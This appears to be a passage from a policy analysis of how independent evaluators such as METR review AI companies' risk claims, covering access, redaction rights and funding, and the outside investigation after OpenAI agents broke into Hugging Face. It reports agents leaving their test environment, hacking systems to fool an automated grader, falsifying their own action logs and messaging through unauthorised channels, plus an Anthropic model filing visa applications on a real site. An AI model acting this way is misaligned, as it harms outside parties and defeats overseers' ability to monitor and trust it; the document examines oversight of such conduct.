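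Deeper access would make OpenAI's approval clause more important, because the company can block more of a report when its conclusions depend more on information that only the company can provide. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving evaluators much the same access as employees, while limiting the company to a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators employee-like access before the paper appeared, but this access alone would not change who approves the report. METR has shown that other terms are possible, since companies had no right to approve the public version of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

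### The six questions

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | Evaluators use their own methods when they test a model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI decided which recommendations reviewers could make. |
| What could outsiders see and verify? | METR saw models with fewer safeguards and their chain of thought. It could not verify OpenAI's assurances. |
| Who paid? | OpenAI offers to pay every evaluator, whatever the result. METR takes no money but uses free model access. |
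| Who could stop or alter publication? | OpenAI, at least where a report depended on non-public information. The supplier terms require its approval for any publication. |
| Who could end the arrangement? | The published excerpts contain no clause on this. OpenAI controls access to its unreleased models. |
| Did a finding oblige anyone to act? | No. OpenAI chose which gpt-oss recommendations to adopt and gave reasons for rejecting the others. |

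## METR's reviews of Anthropic and its four-company pilot

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 2026 it also worked under other terms. It reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk, ran a joint pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over the year, companies gave up much of their power to block METR's conclusions but still controlled which evidence METR could share.

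### Donations, free tokens and a rule on speaking out

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It is funded mainly by donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Schmidt Sciences, and the UK AI Security Institute. A contract to advise the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income. METR's *Updates* report new commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

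METR takes no money from AI companies. It also bans donations made or directed by staff at the leading ones, since they could otherwise fund METR in their employer's place. METR promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

The large exception is METR's free use of models, which companies measure in tokens (fragments of text). A company that fell out with METR could withdraw both the free tokens and early access to its models. METR could probably pay for many tokens with $71 million, but donations can't buy access to an unreleased model.

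METR's confidentiality policy also requires staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and to leave sweeping judgements to METR's official communications. Companies would share very little without some rule like this. But it means the public learns what METR's staff saw almost entirely through published reports, so a company's rights over those reports matter a great deal.

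### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports why it considers the danger from its models to be low. METR had reviewed two earlier reports on sabotage, the risk that a model might secretly work against the people using it. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6: the original of 11 February and a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

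METR was much more critical in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the danger that a model could take over research and development, including research on more powerful AI. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very low.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic understood AI research better than any other field and treated it as an early indicator for the rest. The company therefore considered it safe to assume, for now, that the model couldn't automate research in other dangerous fields either.

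Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its measures of autonomous work, so few of its tests could still support the claim about jobs. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have chosen this answer, and that difference matters a great deal if the aim is to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

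Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But one of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but Anthropic had still counted a missing answer as a no. A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

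METR had several other complaints about the survey:

- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR found no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but it saw only summaries of the messages.
- The opening line told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher risk level in or out. The key question then came under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".
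- METR's own experiments with programmers had made it doubt that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately.
- Sixteen people is a small sample.

A better survey could have fixed only part of Anthropic's argument. Suppose AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people only chose the direction of the research. Anthropic's argument would still imply that the risk was low, because AI research would not be fully automated, but progress could speed up dramatically. METR also wanted Anthropic to explain why AI research would become automated before, say, research on biological weapons.

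### Why METR agreed anyway

METR found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate but agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own measurements of the model and on the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared some useful material, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR didn't think this was enough without the outside evidence.

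That is a sensible judgement about Opus 4.6 as of May. It doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough evidence in February, since the uneventful months after a release can't justify the decision to release. METR didn't rate any of its objections as critical, or severe enough to reject a key conclusion. But it said it would probably have rated some of them that way if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic hadn't supplied more. The mild rating therefore depended in large part on METR's own testing.

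The agreement also covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Claude Mythos Preview, as METR noted. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave so much of its evidence out of the public report.

The review took nine weeks. Anthropic gave METR a private supplement on 6 March 2026, and METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic two versions, one of which allowed for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both on 8 May.

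Those changes were small. Anthropic was to make clear that one person had never answered directly, and to call the improvements in the survey question "modest". In return, METR dropped one significant objection and one minor one from its updated review. Anthropic had not yet published the corrections when the reviews came out, and METR advised readers to use the original review. The corrections would make the Risk Report describe the survey more accurately, but they would not fix the survey's weaknesses.

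Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and a general right to veto the review, but used neither. METR could have disclosed any redaction. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so a veto would have been awkward: people could have asked what happened to the review. METR wants future agreements to allow redaction but not a veto.

The threat of a veto can lead a reviewer to soften its text even if nobody uses the veto, and outsiders can't compare the published review with what METR would have written without that threat. Still, METR wrote in its executive summary, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," which an evaluator mainly trying to please would not write.

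### The four-company pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* looked at AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR examined each company as a whole, including models the public couldn't use, whereas most outside evaluations begin when a company is about to release a model. An assessment like this might have caught the problem at Halden, the invented company whose outside testers saw its chatbot but never learned of the stronger model its engineers had.

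Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR's *Progress Report* mentions details of how the companies had built their models, incidents they had reported privately, and statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look readable. METR tested the models itself on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, but had to take some of the other information on trust.

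Anthropic went further in one respect, by letting a METR researcher spend three weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its agents. An Anthropic employee started this as a separate project, and METR used the results in the pilot.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report without the rest. METR's agreements gave no company the right to approve the public report. The companies got a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Each company could therefore protect its own secrets, but none could control the conclusions or hold up findings about the other three.

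METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

### Silent exit and other limits

METR warned that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Its most important concession was to let each company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the use of its private information.

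The four named companies evidently stayed in the pilot, but readers can't tell whether another company started and then left. A company with alarming results has the most to gain by leaving, so the companies that remain may make the industry look safer than it is. The right to leave could influence the result even if no company used it, because METR had a reason to avoid arguments that might drive a company out.

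In this respect, Anthropic's veto over the May review was the less harmful term, although it sounds worse. Anyone could know that the review existed, so its disappearance would have been obvious.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective call. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR also says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

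METR left some unflattering claims out of the report because it couldn't solidly defend them and didn't consider them particularly relevant to its assessment. Most careful writers would do the same. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, which seems a bigger problem. It found that their monitoring systems varied in quality, and a regulator or large customer would want to know whose was worst.

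METR deserves credit for listing these limits beside its findings, but its progress report to supporters left out silent exit and the unmarked redactions. The report called the pilot "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. That may be true, since there were few others, but a donor who read only the report would trust the pilot more than METR's own caveats justify.

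### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It now lists a second exercise, from August to October, and the dates match a study that covered only Anthropic. The question this time was how much AI was speeding up AI research, short of fully automating it, which METR had accused Anthropic of neglecting in February.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It again took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

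Meanwhile, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the equity condition, but its free tokens and need for access make the condition on operational dependence harder to meet.

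Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, which was more access than it had expected. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumptions, and it fell to 1.4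 when METR included models from other companies.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up. It guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October.

Outsiders can't properly check these judgements. METR says in the redaction statement of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and tell readers which of them depended on missing material. Its report also includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But a reader who doubts the estimate can check it only against the public benchmark analysis, some versions of which show almost no acceleration.

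According to METR, which did not endorse the explanation, Anthropic said it had made the redactions to keep confidential details from helping its rivals speed up. This is a serious reason, because a report on the dangers of faster AI progress would do harm if it taught rivals how to go faster. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

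Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had set out a stricter standard six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that readers might have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators too, which makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring "overly-friendly" ones. She accepted that some redaction was inevitable, but by her standard the November assessment still fell well short, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

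The missing evidence could be shared without being made public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress ask to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would let someone other than METR and Anthropic check the reasoning while keeping the details from competitors.

### The October and November reviews

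METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The first review, published on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, which broadly means models acting against people's intentions when a lot depends on them. The second, published on 5 November, covered automated research, as the May review had. METR wrote the second review as part of the 11-week study, so it could compare the public Risk Report with a private version and with Anthropic's internal data.

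This comparison revealed information that the public could not have found. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research substantially, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

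METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra wrote that, in her reading, they seemed to have crossed it.

In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the evidence for it. In November, it accepted the conclusion about catastrophe but questioned whether Anthropic had placed its models correctly on its own scale. The second disagreement matters more, because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

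Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, but it left in METR's comparison of the private and public versions. OpenAI had asked METR to remove a much less embarrassing comparison, between a draft and the published paper, from its gpt-oss review. But Anthropic's chief executive had already named AI-driven acceleration as his first concern in September, so METR's main finding supported what the company was saying. The finding about the threshold is better evidence of METR's independence because it contradicted the company's public position.

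In May, METR recommended that Anthropic report more indicators that might give early warning of faster progress. The August report included an estimate of the speed-up, but Anthropic was already monitoring for acceleration before the May review and might have published an estimate anyway.

METR could only review the argument Anthropic chose to make. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought it odd that the August report left cyber risks out of its core threats. Mowshowitz also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance structure, was authorised to request an outside review of the report but had not. If the trust commissioned a review, the managers whose decisions were under review would at least not choose the reviewer or the subject.

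### Does METR need the companies more than they need METR?

A reader commenting on METR's summary of the four-company pilot argued that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR itself wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the decision to offer silent exit and smaller judgements along the way.

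No law obliged the companies to take part in the pilot, and each could have left with little embarrassment. If one had, METR would have lost the access that makes its reports different from what anyone can do with a public model. METR also advertises "unprecedented access" to its donors, so losing access might eventually cost it money. Companies can also work with other evaluators. By October 2026 Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to several other organisations. More evaluators could mean more scrutiny, but they also make it easier for a company to do without a difficult one.

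METR has some leverage, though. Donors pay its staff, it can test public models without permission, and its reputation is valuable to a company that wants people to believe its safety claims. Anthropic has publicly pledged to work with outside evaluators, partly by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so it would have to explain a break with METR. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR investigate.

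The published record suggests that METR's dependence affects some decisions more than others. METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold and that the company had removed most of the best evidence. These findings were unwelcome, but METR kept its access after the May review and gained more. METR did make concessions when it negotiated terms, chose which redactions to contest and decided whether to compare companies, and outsiders find those concessions much harder to see than a favourable conclusion. The reader's comment was probably right about the bargaining power in the pilot. It is less true of Anthropic since the company made its pledges, although Anthropic could abandon them.

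### The six questions

| Question | Review of May 2026 | Four-company pilot | Study of Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | Anthropic wrote the argument. METR decided what to criticise in one section of it. | METR designed the process, with concessions to keep the companies involved. | METR controlled its methods. Anthropic could decline requests for information. |
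| What could outsiders see and verify? | METR saw the survey questions and private evidence, but only summaries of the follow-up messages. | METR tested internal models and read their chain of thought. It took some company statements on trust. | METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. It did not try the unreleased models. |
| Who paid? | METR's donors. It also used free tokens from AI companies. | METR's donors, with free tokens. | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic. |
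| Who could stop or alter publication? | Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It did neither. | No company could approve the public report. Each could redact facts about itself. | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. |
| Who could end the arrangement? | Anthropic could stop publication, but the public could know that a review was under way. | Any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its information. | The work depended on Anthropic's continued cooperation, since it held the data. |
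| Did a finding oblige anyone to act? | No. METR expected Anthropic to correct two statements about the survey. | No. | No. METR could report that models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, but it could not make Anthropic respond. |

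## The outside investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI asked METR to examine the hack, whereas METR's earlier work with the company had mostly concerned what a model might do. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

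### Seven questions and six days

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. These closely resembled questions from a proposal METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

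The agreement left out three other questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read came from 7 July or later. The period ended on 13 July because Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access that day. OpenAI had already said publicly that agents had been communicating without permission since May and that they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either.

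The investigators were originally going to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search designed to find every agent that had used the main channel for unauthorised messages.

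The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chain of thought, and an archive of more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on that channel. This test would have exposed a large gap in the transcripts, but it relied on an archive that OpenAI had also supplied.

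The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems or run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

### An AI model as research assistant

METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

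GPT-5.6 Sol's results were unreliable. It overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not state explicitly that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand and warned that other errors probably remained.

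They also wrote that without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. That is surely right, but OpenAI had set the time limit. With several months, people could have read many more of the important passages, or compared GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis with that of another company's model.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The redaction statement on the first page says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

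The exceptions include some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked where they had done so.

Besides making redactions, Wijk and colleagues changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They add in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. Few auditors would admit to these influences, but because of them the report's tone is probably somewhat kind to OpenAI.

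### What the outsiders added

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's 37-page report gave the fuller account of events before and after the attack. It included the embarrassing fact that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test. The outside investigators' 91-page report concentrated on the agents.

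The investigation's best-known finding was that about 700 agents took part in the attack, out of about 1,200 that had exchanged messages. Until then people had believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The outside investigators also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce answers. They broke in mainly to learn how an automated marker would judge their work, so that they could fool it into accepting improperly obtained answers. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but most of those already in contact with one another joined it anyway.

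At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the marker, not people. This still matters to anyone who investigates AI agents, because the agents may have falsified parts of the records that investigators rely on.

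Neither report printed the exact instructions OpenAI had given its agents, though the outside report described them. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the simultaneous release doesn't mean that one report confirms the other. Hugging Face provided a more independent check on part of the story. It had published its own technical account in July, using evidence from its own systems and without needing anyone's permission.

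### Criticism of the terms

A letter to OpenAI from the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report of 3 September that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the investigators to one week of data. The data did cover only one week, though the agreed period was longer. "Dictated" is a little strong, because METR had drafted most of the questions and OpenAI provided more data when asked. But OpenAI chose the dates, and the investigators could not insist on questions it rejected.

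Other researchers soon found evidence outside those limits, including nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. By mid-September, six research groups had reported at least 10 more undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

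Wijk and colleagues came close to this subject when they mentioned, in a footnote to their report, that several researchers they spoke to had described the models' general tendency to set up improvised message boards since at least May. An investigator free to ask about a broader pattern would have followed that up.

Some readers objected to the word "independent". One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, praised the authors but argued that OpenAI had gained the publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. Another was grateful for the report and thought it much better than having only OpenAI's account. That was true for the agents' behaviour, but the public still had little except OpenAI's word on whether the company should have stopped the test sooner.

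METR's reply to this kind of criticism is largely in its report, which lists the limits at length. Wijk and colleagues also called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and described OpenAI's staff as very forthcoming. The praise is fair for the transcripts, since companies rarely show outsiders so much raw reasoning, but the exercise sets a poor precedent for who decides what investigators may ask.

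OpenAI described the work fairly narrowly in its technical report, as a third-party assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident". It had separately hired advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and suggest improvements. The journalist behind Platformer pointed out that OpenAI didn't have to publish this much detail or let the researchers in.

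### OpenAI's answers to Congress

House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI with questions on 31 July, before the investigation was finished. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter from the same day, called for a congressional inquiry and asked lawmakers to consider independent oversight of AI companies.

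The Democratic representative Greg Casar sent OpenAI a list of questions on 10 August and asked it to release its logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August, citing its own publications and the METR and Redwood report, among other things. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" and wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release".

This exchange is the clearest sign of reputational cover in the case. OpenAI cited the outside report in its answer to Casar, a lawmaker whose questions went well beyond what the report covered. The investigators had agreed not to assess any of OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident. Casar asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, how OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework,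 and whether it had told any government agency about the incident. He also noted that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that testing had continued both times.

Senator Blumenthal's letter of 9 September asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information for the investigation, why it had provided data for such a limited period, and what part its board's safety committee had played. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry as chair of a subcommittee on disaster management and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

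Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report. METR's statement about redactions covers only the outsiders' report, so it doesn't contradict his complaint. Nobody outside OpenAI had vouched for the redactions in the company's own report. OpenAI did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

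### The Senate hearing and its results

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman declined an invitation to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Chris Painter, METR's president, testified. He wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had been observed doing.

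Painter described the number of agents, their attempts to conceal cheating and the larger project behind the attack. Without the August investigation, the senators would have had only OpenAI's account of these facts, and nobody from OpenAI to question about it. But based on that investigation, METR could not tell the senators whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate.

The other witnesses wanted changes in law or practice. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay for serious harm even if nobody can prove the company was careless. Hawley favoured requiring companies to remedy any damage their AI causes. Several senators worried that stricter rules would help China overtake the United States.

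Congress had passed no law in response by December 2026, though Blumenthal was promoting a bill to require independent audits. The main federal action came from the White House in October, after a different incident prompted it. Anthropic had disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website during testing. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's new AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing the reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

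A lawsuit may eventually produce more evidence, because a judge could order OpenAI to hand over documents if the case goes ahead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued the company in California on 29 September to stop its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

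OpenAI also let outsiders examine one subject that the August terms had excluded. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Three weeks is a big improvement on six days, but the access again depended on OpenAI's agreement.

### The access METR had asked for

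METR's July proposal is a fair standard for judging the investigation because METR wrote it before agreeing to OpenAI's terms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

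| METR's proposal | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, as training was out of scope |
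| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

Running the models matters because transcripts record only what happened in a single run. With access to the internal model, the investigators could have repeated the test with a solvable task, or with a clear warning not to leave the test environment, and seen whether the agents still misbehaved. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Such experiments can be expensive, but they could help show whether a company's planned fix deals with the cause.

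METR said that a narrower first investigation could quickly give the public basic facts, and the August report did this well. A full inquiry into the causes would still have to follow, but the published terms did not commit OpenAI to one.

### A public investigator

Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued for a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents without the company's consent. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined this incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general were interested, but Arnold and Llerena thought no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. The body they proposed could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in specialists such as METR.

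They and others draw a comparison with plane crashes, which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates whether or not the airline agrees. Compulsory access would remove the pressure that Wijk and colleagues described in their footnote, because companies would not need encouragement to accept an investigation they couldn't refuse.

The analogy is limited because plane crashes are hard to hide, while Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, feared that many incidents involving AI agents never become public. A public investigator would therefore need companies to report incidents. It would also have to work fast. METR and Redwood were at OpenAI nine days after the company found evidence that its agents were responsible, and a government body that first had to negotiate security clearances might arrive much later. Without its own computing budget, the investigator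 would end up relying on free access to a company's models to analyse that company's misbehaving agents.

Choosing the staff could be contentious. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worked on AI risk. A public body would have more legitimacy than investigators chosen by the company, but whichever party disliked its conclusions could attack it too.

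Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposed a bipartisan commission to work out the government's role, but thought a requirement for independent reviewers embedded in AI companies should not wait for it. Reviewers already inside OpenAI might have seen the warnings in June, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

### The six questions

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
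| Who set the scope? | OpenAI set the dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly close to METR's own, and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. |
| What could outsiders see and verify? | They saw about 1,300 transcripts and a large archive of messages. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems. |
| Who paid? | METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used about $400,000 of free model access. |
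| Who could stop or alter publication? | OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from the broad scope and terms. The report mentions no right to block publication altogether. |
| Who could end the arrangement? | The report does not say. The work depended on OpenAI's premises, data and staff. |
| Did a finding oblige anyone to act? | No. OpenAI said it had improved its monitoring and the isolation of its tests, but the investigators could not assess those changes. |

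## The UK AI Security Institute's agreements with AI companies

Arnold and Llerena wanted a public body that could investigate an AI company without its consent. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has much of the expertise for this but no powers of compulsion. It tests advanced models for dangers to national security and public safety, often before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Every test of an unreleased model has therefore depended on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

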